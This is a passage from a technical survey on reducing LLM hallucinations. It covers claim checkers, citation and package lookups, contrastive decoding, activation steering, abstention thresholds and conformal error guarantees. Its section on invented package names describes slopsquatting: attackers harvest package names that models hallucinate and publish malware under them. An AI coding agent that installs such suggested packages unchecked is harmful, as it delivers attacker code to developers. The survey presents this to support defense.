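Even the strictest of these missed a fifth of the unsupported claims. Progress has also been slow. *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports a score of 77.4% for a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, a checker from 2024. The paper's own model, with only 1 billion parameters, reached 78.1% by writing a short rationale before each verdict. Its small lead may be due to training on examples from the same collection of datasets used to test it. Some of the remaining errors may come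 from disputed labels, because every leading system scores only about 60% on one of the eleven datasets.

False alarms are a bigger problem in practice than these scores suggest. On RAGTruth, where about 8% of the claims lack support, GauntletScore caught 91% of the unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 15% of the supported ones. It produced about 1,150 correct flags and 2,280 false alarms, so only a third of its flags were right. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) used MiniCheck on summaries of résumés, then had a person and two judge models review 50 of the flagged sentences. All three found that most were paraphrases of the source. Software that deletes every flagged sentence will remove a lot of accurate text, so it makes sense to have a stronger model review the flags first.

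Small checkers are especially weak on arithmetic. Rao and colleagues turned school mathematics problems into claims, half of them false, and both MiniCheck and ThinknCheck judged only about 52% of them correctly. Extra training on scientific and mathematical claims raised ThinknCheck's accuracy to 61%. An ordinary program can recompute a total far more reliably.

### Lowering the cost of a judge

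A judge model that rereads a long document for every claim is slow and expensive. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *PremiseCheck*, measured this on comments from peer reviews, where the task is to find comments that misstate the paper. Their alternative has GPT-5.5 turn each comment into explicit statements without reading the paper. A decision model called Jev then checks each statement against the paper, and the comment gets the score of its weakest statement. On reviews of language-processing papers, the results were:

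| Method | AUROC | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 reads the paper and judges the comment | 0.63 | 100% | 100% |
| Jev judges the whole comment | 0.50 | 2% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 splits the comment, Jev checks the parts | 0.63 | 25% | 45% |

Jev was no better than guessing on whole comments because reviewers often imply a claim instead of stating it. For example, "Did the authors test other models?" suggests that they didn't. Once GPT-5.5 had written out such claims, Jev's calls cost a total of $0.0015 per comment. On reviews from two other fields, the same method's AUROCs were 0.02 to 0.03 lower than those of GPT-5.5 alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

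An AUROC of 0.63 is low, so even the expensive judge was of limited use on this task. The division of labour should still apply to other long documents. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses a similar one: a language model reads only the short answer, and a 435-million-parameter encoder compares the answer's claims with the source.

A team can also save money by calling the large model only when the small ones are unsure. In GauntletScore's test, two small decision models both confidently accepted 20% of the claims, and 98.7% of those verdicts were right. The other 80% still went to the frontier model, so the savings were limited.

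### Citations, database fields and code

A program can check some claims by looking them up, without using a language model. Invented court cases are the best-known example. Hobbs and Hinson cite a public database that listed 2,292 court cases involving fabricated or suspect AI content by November 2026. In one of them, a law firm's AI tool had produced nine citations, eight of which were fictitious. A lookup in a case-law database would have caught these before anyone filed them.

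To check a cited paper, the program should look up its identifier and compare the title, authors and year with the record, because an invented reference may carry the identifier of a different, real paper. To check a web address, it should fetch the page, not just confirm that the site exists.

A citation can pass all of these tests without supporting the claim. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) studied cases in which a model cites a source for a claim it didn't draw from that source. In the experiment, four words pasted into a passage were its only link to the claim. The baseline model then cited the passage in about 14% of cases on Natural Questions and 3% on RAGTruth, and never did so in the control cases. A program that only confirmed that the cited passages existed would have accepted all of these citations, because the passages were in the prompt. A check for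 support should catch more of them, although small checkers can make a similar mistake. ThinknCheck's most common error on LLM-AggreFact was to accept claims because they reused the document's words.

Prices, doses and order numbers are easy to validate if the model puts them in separate fields, which a program can compare with a database. Numbers in ordinary sentences are harder to check. One rule in GauntletScore compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. It rejected 107 supported claims, perhaps because people round numbers and change units, and caught only 29 unsupported ones. Treating a mismatch as a reason to look more closely is safer than treating it as proof of an error.

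A program can check generated code by looking up its function names in the library's documentation, or by running it and reading any errors. An error message gives the model new information, so a second attempt is more likely to succeed than unaided self-correction. But code can run without errors and still not do what the user asked, and a test won't reveal an invented function on a line it never reaches.

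### Invented package names

Programmers install most libraries, or packages, by name from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If a model invents a package name, the installation normally fails. But anyone can register an unused name, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. An attacker can therefore prompt models for code, collect the invented names, and upload malware under them. The next developer who installs one of those packages because a model suggested it installs the malware. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for this attack, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

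The first large study of invented packages, by Spracklen and colleagues, covered 576,000 code samples and 16 models from 2023 and 2024. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) recounts that the commercial models in that study invented an average of 5.2% of the packages they mentioned, and the open models 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%. The study found 205,474 different invented names.

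Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026, without search or other tools, and collected 199,840 answers:

| Model | Package mentions that were invented | Answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

These rates are about the same as those of the better commercial models in 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the test, no longer stands out from the commercial ones. GPT-5.4-mini's figure in the last column is low partly because the model declined or returned no usable code for nearly a third of the prompts. The models have successors by now, and a coding agent that can search the registry may do much better.

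The rate also depends on the question. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) describes asking 17 models for help with an npm package that doesn't exist. Sixteen treated the package as real, and DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an install command, configuration options and a security tip. Software should therefore check package names in the user's prompt as well as in the answer.

A lookup in the registry catches most invented names, but it can raise false alarms. In Python, a module's import name often differs from its package's name. The module `PIL`, for example, comes in the package Pillow. Earlier versions of Churilov's study counted many such imports as invented, and correcting this and other mistakes lowered every model's measured rate of invented names by about a fifth.

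The lookup can also miss dangerous names. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested small coding models with a detector that looks each name up on PyPI, then uses a classifier to judge the registered ones by ten features of the name and its registry record. Half of the names it flagged already existed on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, so the lookup alone would have passed them. Examples include `pil` and `faiss`, which are also the names of real modules, so some of the flagged code may have been correct, although the install command `pip install pil` would still be wrong.

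Attackers don't seem to have exploited invented package names widely so far. Of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov tracked, 25 appeared in a registry within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had earlier removed as malware. All five models suggested the same 104 names, so a single malicious package could reach users of several companies' models.

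Other researchers try to stop the model from producing such names in the first place. *PackMonitor* (2026) monitors the model as it generates code and is meant to eliminate invented packages. Spracklen and colleagues have since tried adaptive unlearning, which trains a model to suppress invented names and uses the registry to decide which names are real. They warn that an attacker could defeat this by registering the invented names first, because the training would then treat them as real.

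An engineer can reduce the risk without changing the model by letting coding agents install only packages from an approved list. For any other name, software can check the package's age, look for it in a database of known malware, and ask a person to approve it. These checks have to come before installation, because installing a malicious package to test whether the code works may run the attacker's program.

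## Can changes to decoding or activations make a frozen model more accurate?

Before a false statement reaches the draft, software that runs an open model can also change the token scores used by the decoding rule, or the hidden states that produce those scores, without changing the model's weights. Both approaches improved results on a well-known test of truthfulness in 2023. In retests on models from 2024, most gains were small or absent, and some models got worse. Neither approach supplies new facts, so at best it helps a model use what it has already learned or what its prompt contains.

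### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding compares two predictions of the next token. One is the prediction the engineer prefers, p, and the other is a reference, r, which usually comes from a weaker model or from the same model with some information removed. Huang gives a general score for a candidate token w, which in simplified notation is

score(w) = a × ln p(w) − b × ln r(w)

where a and b are weights, both 1 in the simplest version. A token scores well if the preferred prediction gives it much more probability than the reference does.

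The subtraction can give a very unlikely token a huge score if its reference probability is tiny. *Contrastive Decoding* (2022), which used a large model for the preferred prediction and a small one for the reference, therefore allows only tokens that are sufficiently probable under the large model. A common rule keeps tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability.

Suppose a model has to complete "The capital of Washington State is", and three of the candidates are:

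| Token | Preferred | Reference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 50% | 50% | ln 1 = 0 |
| Olympia | 40% | 10% | ln 4 = 1.39 |
| Tacoma | 2% | 0.1% | ln 20 = 3.00 |

Ordinary decoding would most often pick Seattle, which is wrong. Tacoma has the highest contrast score but is excluded because it falls below the 5% cutoff. Of the remaining two, Olympia scores higher, and converting the scores back into probabilities gives Olympia 80% and Seattle 20%.

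The calculation selects Olympia because its probability differs more between the two predictions, not because anything in the calculation identifies the true capital. The result therefore depends on what the reference lacks.

### What the reference leaves out

Context-aware decoding uses the model's prediction from the same prompt without the passage as its reference. It raises the probability of tokens that the passage made more likely, so the model follows the passage more closely. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) reported a 14.3% gain on measures of factuality for LLaMA's summaries. The method was especially good at overriding the model's memory when the passage contradicted it.

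That is harmful when the passage is wrong. Say a company was founded in 1921, but the passage has a misprint and gives 1912:

| Year | With the passage | Without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 (true) | 50% | 70% | −0.34 |
| 1912 (misprint) | 45% | 1% | 3.81 |

Suppose a passage in the prompt misprints a year, but the model still gives the correct year the highest probability. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, would output the correct year. Context-aware decoding can pick the misprint instead, because it favors tokens whose probability falls when the passage is removed, and the misprint's probability falls most.

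DoLa, by Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), takes its reference from an earlier layer of the same model. For each token, the software goes through these steps:

1. Apply the model's last step, which turns a hidden state into logits, to the hidden states of several earlier layers. Each layer then has its own prediction.
2. Find the layer whose prediction differs most from the final one.
3. Subtract that layer's log-probabilities from the final layer's, with the same cutoff for implausible tokens.

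The idea is that facts enter the prediction in the later layers. When LLaMA-7B wrote that Wole Soyinka was the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize, in 1986, its predictions for the name and the year kept changing in the last few layers, while its predictions for words such as "was" and "the" had settled by the middle layers. However, Huang notes that a token's probability can also grow from layer to layer because the model is following an instruction in the prompt or becoming more confident in a mistake.

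*DeCoRe* (2024) weakens the reference in a more targeted way. It switches off retrieval heads, the parts of the model that copy information from earlier in the text, and adjusts the strength of the contrast according to the model's uncertainty. *PruneCD* (2025) uses a copy of the model with some layers removed, and *DHI* (2026) trains a model to hallucinate and uses it as the reference. A weakened model may lose ordinary language ability along with the ability the designers meant to remove, and the contrast then favors the wrong tokens.

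These methods generally require running the model on your own machines. DoLa slowed generation by only 1 to 8%. Context-aware decoding and DeCoRe need a second prediction for every token, so they can take up to about twice as much computation. *Thinking by Subtraction* (2026) reduces the extra computation by contrasting the two predictions only where the model is uncertain.

### What lowering the temperature changes

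Temperature is a simpler change to the token scores that many hosted models offer as a setting. The software divides every logit by the temperature before it computes the probabilities. For example, a temperature of 0.5 turns probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% into about 87%, 12% and 2%. A temperature of 0 conventionally means greedy decoding.

Lowering the temperature doesn't change the order of the tokens, so its effect on accuracy depends on whether the most likely answer is right. Suppose a model gives the right one-token answer 30% of the time at temperature 1. Greedy decoding will always be right if every wrong answer has a probability of 20% or less, and always wrong if one of them has a probability of 40%.

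Lowering the temperature therefore prevents errors caused by unlucky sampling, but not errors that the model has learned as the most likely answer. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) used greedy decoding to test LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA's 817 questions about common misconceptions. Only 31.6% of the model's answers were true.

A low temperature also makes a model repeat the same answer, which can make it look reliable. Software that estimates risk from agreement between answers should sample the answers it compares at a higher temperature, even if it shows the user the greedy answer.

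### DoLa's results on LLaMA

In the open-ended version of TruthfulQA, judge models rate each answer for truth and for informativeness. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative, so the main score is the share of answers that are both. For LLaMA-33B, Chuang and colleagues reported:

| | Ordinary decoding | DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| True and informative | 31.7% | 49.1% |
| True | 62.5% | 56.4% |
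| Informative | 69.0% | 92.4% |
| "I have no comment" | 38.1% | 8.2% |

With DoLa, the model declined far fewer questions. The main score, which is the percentage of answers that were both true and informative, rose by 17 points. Truthfulness fell by 6 points because the model also gave more answers that were informative but false. For example, when asked about the effects of red shoes, the model replied "I have no comment" without DoLa. With DoLa, it answered that red shoes make it harder to hide, which the judge marked as false.

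DoLa made the model answer more often, and it also raised the share of informative answers that were true from 46% to 53%. Which version is better depends on the product. A medical assistant might be better off with the original model, which declined more questions and made fewer false statements. The other three sizes of LLaMA declined fewer questions to begin with, and DoLa raised their truthfulness by 4 to 12 points.

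Contrasting two models had the opposite effect on LLaMA-33B, which declined to answer 62.7% of the questions when LLaMA-7B was the reference. The prompt mentioned "I have no comment" as a possible reply, and Chuang and colleagues suspect that the larger model was better at following this instruction. If so, the subtraction would have exaggerated that difference along with any difference in knowledge.

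### Do the gains survive on newer models?

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested DoLa on ten models. They used the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, in which a program checks whether the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the false ones. Even with the best settings they found for each model, only two of the ten improved on this measure. Five stayed the same and three got worse. Some of the results were:

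| Model | Ordinary decoding | DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B (2023) | 26% | 32% |
| Pythia 6.9B (2023) | 23% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 32% | 32% |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 35% | 35% |
| Qwen 2 7B (2024) | 39% | 37% |
| Qwen 2 72B (2024) | 44% | 39% |

They also found that the original study scored multiple-choice answers by adding up the raw contrast scores of each answer's tokens without first converting them into probabilities. This flaw can favour or penalize an answer for its length. Fixing it cut DoLa's gain for LLaMA 7B from 23 points to 11 on a second measure, which counts the probability given to all the correct answers.

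Da Silva and colleagues then looked at how the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers change from layer to layer. Both start low and begin to rise sharply at the same layer. An earlier layer therefore contains little information for telling them apart, which would explain why subtracting it seldom helps.

Multiple-choice scores don't show what a model writes when it answers freely. Murphy, Rizvi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Decoding Methods for LLM-based Agents*, tested this on questions that require several facts. In one set-up, the software retrieved a single paragraph and the model wrote a short answer. The scores below are F1, the overlap between the words of the answer and those of the reference, on a scale from 0 to 100:

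| Decoding | Qwen2-7B, HotpotQA | Qwen2-7B, 2WikiMultihopQA | Llama3-8B, HotpotQA | Llama3-8B, 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.0 | 21.0 | 39.5 | 35.7 |
| Context-aware | 21.7 | 12.2 | 37.8 | 29.7 |
| DoLa | 20.2 | 12.6 | 39.9 | 36.3 |
| DeCoRe | 23.3 | 17.6 | 40.0 | 35.8 |

All three methods hurt Qwen. With Llama, context-aware decoding hurt too, while DoLa and DeCoRe changed the score by less than a point. The retrieved paragraph contained the answer to only 28% of the HotpotQA questions and 19% of the others. Context-aware decoding was therefore often pushing the model towards a text that couldn't answer the question. (Murphy and colleagues used each method's default settings, so tuning might have reduced some of the losses.)

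They also ran the models as agents that could search repeatedly. Qwen's score on HotpotQA rose from 19.5 with ordinary decoding to 28.5 with context-aware decoding and 32.6 with DoLa. But Qwen finished only 47.9% of its runs in the required format with ordinary decoding, compared with 74.5% with context-aware decoding. If unfinished runs scored zero, the finished ones averaged about 41 with ordinary decoding and 38 with context-aware decoding. The whole gain from context-aware decoding would then have come from better formatting, which a clearer prompt might also have achieved. Llama gained at most 1 point as an agent, and context-aware decoding lowered its HotpotQA score by nearly 8 points.

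*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about models that answer questions about images. It found that the contrast carried no information about whether a question would lead to a hallucination. It attributes the gains on standard tests to a change in decoding behaviour and recommends comparing any such method with greedy decoding. The result may not apply to text-only models, but the same comparison is easy to run on them.

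### Steering the hidden states

Inference-Time Intervention, the steering method by Li and colleagues, works on the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a layer that draw on other tokens. The steps are:

1. Pair the TruthfulQA questions with their true and false answers, which gives 5,918 labelled examples, and run the model on each one.
2. Save every head's output at the last token and train a probe on each head to separate true answers from false ones. In LLaMA-7B, the best probe was right 83.3% of the time.
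3. Select the heads with the most accurate probes. Li and colleagues settled on 48.
4. For each selected head, subtract its average output for false answers from its average output for true answers, and scale the result to length 1. This is the direction θ.
5. While the model generates an answer, add α × σ × θ to the head's output at each new token. Here σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ, and α sets the strength.

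In the main comparison, the best strength was α = 20, which shifts each selected head by 20 standard deviations, far outside its normal range along that direction. The shift is the same for every prompt and token, so an engineer can store it in the model's bias terms and steer the model without extra computation.

The results for LLaMA-7B included a control with random directions:

| Direction added | True and informative | Cross-entropy on web text |
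|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 2.16 |
| Random | 31.2% | 2.19 |
| The probe's weights | 34.8% | 2.21 |
| Difference between the averages | 42.3% | 2.41 |

Random directions barely helped, so disturbing the model is not enough to produce the gain. The last column measures the side effect as cross-entropy on ordinary web text, which is the average negative log-probability the model gives the actual next token. Lower is better. A rise from 2.16 to 2.41 is equivalent to going from 8.7 equally likely choices for the next token to 11.1.

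Larger gains came with larger side effects. Steering raised the main score of Vicuna, a chat model based on LLaMA, from 51.5% to 74.0%, but it also raised cross-entropy from 2.63 to 3.36, or from about 14 equally likely tokens to 29 by the same conversion. Li and colleagues also found that stronger steering made LLaMA reply "I have no comment" more often.

Putting solved examples in the prompt is much simpler than steering, and it worked better. When Li and colleagues allowed each method to use 5% of the TruthfulQA questions, steering scored 43.5%, solved examples scored 49.5%, and the two together scored 51.4%. Solved examples require only text access to the model, so they are the natural baseline for any steering method.

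Li and colleagues also tested the TruthfulQA directions on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, counting the model as correct when it gave the true answer a higher probability than a plausible false one. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. The model didn't write its own answers in this test, so the results don't show whether its written answers would also improve.

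### Edits that depend on the hidden state

Adding a fixed vector also moves hidden states that needed no correction. Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, and a positive first number indicates truth. Adding (2, 0) moves (−1, 2) to (1, 2), as intended. But it also moves (3, 1), whose first number was already positive, to (5, 1), increasing its length from 3.2 to 5.1.

*Householder Pseudo-Rotation* (2024) points out that large additions can drastically change the lengths of hidden states, which are normally consistent within a layer. Its method edits only the states on the wrong side and preserves their length. In the example, a reflection would turn (−1, 2) into (1, 2) and leave (3, 1) unchanged.

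Spectral editing, another method from 2024, transforms the hidden state with a matrix instead of adding a vector. According to Huang, the software builds this matrix by measuring how the model's hidden states for neutral text vary together with those for positive and negative examples. It can then keep the directions associated with true answers and remove those associated with false ones. How much a hidden state changes depends on how much of each direction it contains.

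Some more recent methods rotate the hidden state by an amount that depends on the input, while others make the smallest correction that moves it past a threshold. Another limits the edit to disturb attention as little as possible. These designs may reduce side effects, but they still need a direction that separates true from false answers to the product's own questions.

### Retests of steering

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, steered six chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on TruthfulQA questions. They used a probe's weights as the steering direction, which they added to the activations at one layer for every token. On 617 questions held out from training, Qwen2-7B's error rate fell from 56% to 52%. Steering in the opposite direction raised it to 61%.

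The 9.1-point shift reported in the paper is the difference between the two extremes. Compared with the unsteered model, the improvement is about 4 points, or roughly 25 questions. Random directions changed the error rate by only 0.8 points, and directions at right angles to the learned one changed it by 0.3. Across the six models, the difference between extremes ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points. The effect therefore seems real, but the steered Qwen model still answered more than half the questions wrong.

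The probe detected false answers with an AUROC of 0.94 when the dataset supplied the answers. A direction can therefore detect falsehoods very well but have little influence on what the model writes.

A steering vector may also be useless on other questions, since probes trained on a single dataset often transfer poorly. For chat models, Cho and colleagues raised probes' average AUROC on new datasets from 0.39–0.66 to 0.73–0.91 by training on several datasets together. This suggests that steering vectors should also be built from varied examples, but they did not test whether steering carries over to new datasets.

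An average gain can also hide answers that got worse. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built steering vectors for various behaviours with seven types of prompt. All seven types had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely across individual examples and was often the opposite of what was intended. Steering was more effective when the activation differences between positive and negative training examples pointed in similar directions. An engineer can check this before deployment by computing the difference for each pair of examples and measuring the angles between these differences.

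*SteerCheck* (2026) argues that a vector can beat the random-direction control for reasons other than truth, for instance because it makes the model more inclined to contradict the user. A stricter control builds the vector from the same examples but swaps the "true" and "false" labels in a random selection of pairs. However, the resulting vector can still point in the original direction. If ten pairs all have the same difference d, swapping the labels in four of them gives a total of 6d − 4d = 2d, which is the original vector once scaled to the original length. In *SteerCheck*'s tests, which covered one behaviour and one layer per model, vectors with shuffled labels did keep much of the original direction.

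Some test sets are also too small to detect modest gains. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) uses only a tenth of TruthfulQA, and half of that goes to building the vector. This leaves about 41 questions for testing truthfulness, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of around 15 points, several times the improvement that Cho and colleagues measured for Qwen.

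Steering can also change features of the text such as the depth of reasoning and the use of evidence. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026) examines these changes and tries to restore the features without losing the intended effect. A test that only counts true answers would miss a drop in depth of reasoning or use of evidence. Huang suggests trying several steering strengths and comparing methods under a fixed limit on how much other abilities may decline. For a support bot, that could mean choosing the strength that gives the fewest false answers while the bot still solves, say, 98% of the tasks it solved before.

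## When should a system withhold an answer, and can its error rate be guaranteed?

Retrieval, checks and steering all leave some wrong answers, so a system also needs a rule for when to give no answer. The right rule depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Models follow such a rule poorly when it appears only in the prompt, and software that applies it to a risk score usually does better. With at least about a hundred graded questions, software can also guarantee a limit on the error rate, but the guarantee holds only on average and only for questions like the graded ones.

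### The break-even rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t turns this into p − t, so answering has a higher expected score than declining exactly when p is above t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues misprints it as 2). An answer with an 80% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, and one with a 70% chance has an expected score of −0.2. The penalty rises to 9 points at t = 0.9 and 99 points at t = 0.99.

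A team can also calculate the threshold from the costs. If a wrong answer costs λ times as much as a right one gains, the threshold is a probability of λ/(1 + λ) that the answer is right. Say a right answer from a support bot saves a company $2, and a wrong one costs it $38 in refunds and staff time. Then λ is 19, and the bot should answer only when it is more than 95% likely to be right. If declining costs $1 because an employee has to take over, the threshold falls to 92.5%.

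Papers scale the points differently. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. The 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues gives 1 point for a right answer, t for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. All of these scoring rules have the same break-even point, because you can convert one into another by multiplying every score by a constant or adding a constant to every score.

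### Putting the threshold in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt so that the model can decide when to answer. They tried this on four frontier models, which declined more often as the threshold t rose. But Moon (2026) recounts in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored worse than a program that declines every question.

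In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, varying the penalty from 0.1 to 100. The models answered almost every question whatever the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, their scores, adjusted for the size of the penalty, ranged from −0.52 to −0.86. When software instead applied the break-even rule to each model's stated confidence, the scores rose to between −0.46 and just under 0.

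Declining every question scores 0, so even the improved versions would have scored higher by never answering. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often have useful information about their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. Overconfidence also explains part of the failure. GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence averaged 91% and differed from its accuracy by 84 percentage points on average.

Moon's experiment separated the effect of the threshold from that of the wording. It tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. With t = 0.75 in the prompt, the models declined 20% of the questions on average. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased the share declined, but it lowered it by 0.8 percentage points. Two paraphrases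 of the same rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%.

Moon also told the models how likely their answer was to be right, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04. The larger Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on this test, but raising the threshold barely changed how often it declined ordinary questions.

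Other tests suggest that bigger models respond more, but unreliably. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a prompt that worked for GPT-4o left Gemma 3 27B declining fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the researchers generated 20 paraphrases to find a better one. *I-CALM* (2026) describes prompts that announce the payoffs and ask for the model's confidence. According to Moon, the reward for declining had far more influence in those tests than the penalty for errors. (Developers can also train a model to follow a stated threshold, though *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier attempt left hallucination rates largely unchanged from one threshold to another.)

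The alternative is to keep the threshold out of the prompt. In Moon's version, the model answers every question, then judges in a separate prompt whether its answer is correct. Software converts that judgement into a probability, using graded questions, and compares it with t:

| Threshold | Questions answered | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 89% |

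At t = 0.5 this clearly scored higher than the "I abstain" line, but at the stricter thresholds the two were close. The conversion to probabilities is essential. In a follow-up on one model at t = 0.75, the system lost 0.89 points per question when it used the unconverted judgements. With 100 graded questions for the conversion, it did slightly worse than declining every question, and with 200 it did slightly better.

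### Conformal factuality

A converted probability can still be wrong, and nothing described so far limits how often the system makes mistakes. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, uses graded examples to set a threshold that does. The limit holds with any risk score, but a poor score makes the system withhold more answers.

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, use this to remove claims from a long answer until, for a chosen share of answers, everything left is true:

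1. Collect graded answers, split them into claims, and give each claim a confidence score. The best score in their tests was the number of times the claim appeared in five more sampled answers.
2. For each graded answer, find the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim.
3. Sort these cut-offs from lowest to highest. With n graded answers and an allowed failure rate α, take the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
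4. In each new answer, delete the claims that score below this cut-off and have the model join the rest into fluent text.

For example, a graded answer might have four claims. Two true ones score 0.9 and 0.8, a false one scores 0.6, and a third true one scores 0.5. The lowest safe cut-off is just above 0.6, which removes the false claim but also the true one at 0.5.

With 99 graded answers and an allowed failure rate of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the software uses the 90th smallest cut-off. This works because, if the new answer and the 99 old ones all come from the same source, the cut-off that the new answer needs is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and in that case the chosen cut-off is high enough to remove all the new answer's false claims. 99 examples can't support a failure rate below 1%, because the position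 would be 100 and there are only 99 cut-offs.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4 with 50 prompts from each of three datasets. For biographies, the share of answers with no false claim rose from about 25% to about 80%, but the method removed roughly half the claims. For real Google searches, the share rose by about 15 percentage points, and the method removed a quarter of the claims. For mathematics problems, the share rose by about as much, and the method removed only a tenth of the claims. The method removed a smaller share of claims where GPT-4 had originally made fewer errors.

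The shortened answers remained readable. A biography of the journalist Michael Valpy lost his date and place of birth and a claim about award nominations, but kept the description of his career. In another case, GPT-4 had listed four people named John Estes, and only the blues singer remained.

Deleting claims one by one is riskier when they depend on each other. If a solution contains "x = 3" and "so x + 2 = 5", removing the first step leaves the second without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method so that the remaining steps must be correct and form a coherent argument.

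### Conformal abstention

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, apply a similar rule to whole answers. The software gives each answer a confidence score and declines if the score is below a threshold. It picks the lowest threshold for which

(wrong answers given to the graded questions + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 graded questions and a limit of 10%, the system may give at most 9 wrong answers to them.

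They tested this on Gemini Pro. For each question, the model gave its likeliest answer and ten sampled ones, then estimated how many of the ten had the same meaning as the first. They compared this match score with the log-probability of the answer. The results below are for the largest calibration sets, 800 questions for TriviaQA and 3,200 for Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about people's schedules:

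| Test and limit | Score | Declined | Wrong, out of questions asked | Wrong, out of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 20% | Matches | 11.5% | 14.2% | 16% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Matches | 65.3% | 7.1% | 20% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Log-probability | 54.4% | 6.2% | 14% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Matches | 33.1% | 3.5% | 5% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Log-probability | 61.4% | 3.8% | 10% |

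The system stayed under the limit every time, but the limit applies to wrong answers per question asked, not to selective risk, the share of given answers that are wrong. On TriviaQA, 20% of the answers given under the 10% limit were wrong. The stricter limit had a higher selective risk than the looser one because only about 13% of the additional answers it withheld were wrong. The test set had only 200 questions, so this rise may be due to chance, but the guarantee does not rule out such a rise.

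With a simpler score, a count of matching answers, the system declined every TriviaQA question under the 10% limit. This is probably because the model gave the same wrong answer in all ten samples for about a tenth of the questions, and no threshold on that score could separate those answers from the right ones.

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) offers a guarantee on the selective risk, the error rate among the answers given, which matters more to users than the error rate over all questions. The selective risk is harder to guarantee because a stricter threshold may raise the share of given answers that are wrong even as it reduces their number. An engineer can also fix a threshold first, then estimate the selective risk on a fresh graded sample and report the usual confidence interval.

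### What exactly is guaranteed?

If a team draws its graded examples and one new question at random from the same source, sets the threshold, and repeats the whole procedure many times, the labelling method would mark the new answer as a failure in at most a fraction α of the repetitions. For conformal factuality, a failure is an answer that still contains a false claim. For conformal abstention, it is a wrong answer that the system did not withhold.

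A 10% error limit applies to the average over questions, so it doesn't mean that each answer is 90% likely to be true. A system could meet the limit by getting every question about opening hours right and 20% of medication questions wrong, if users ask both equally often. A team that needs the limit to hold for medication has to calibrate a separate threshold on graded medication questions.

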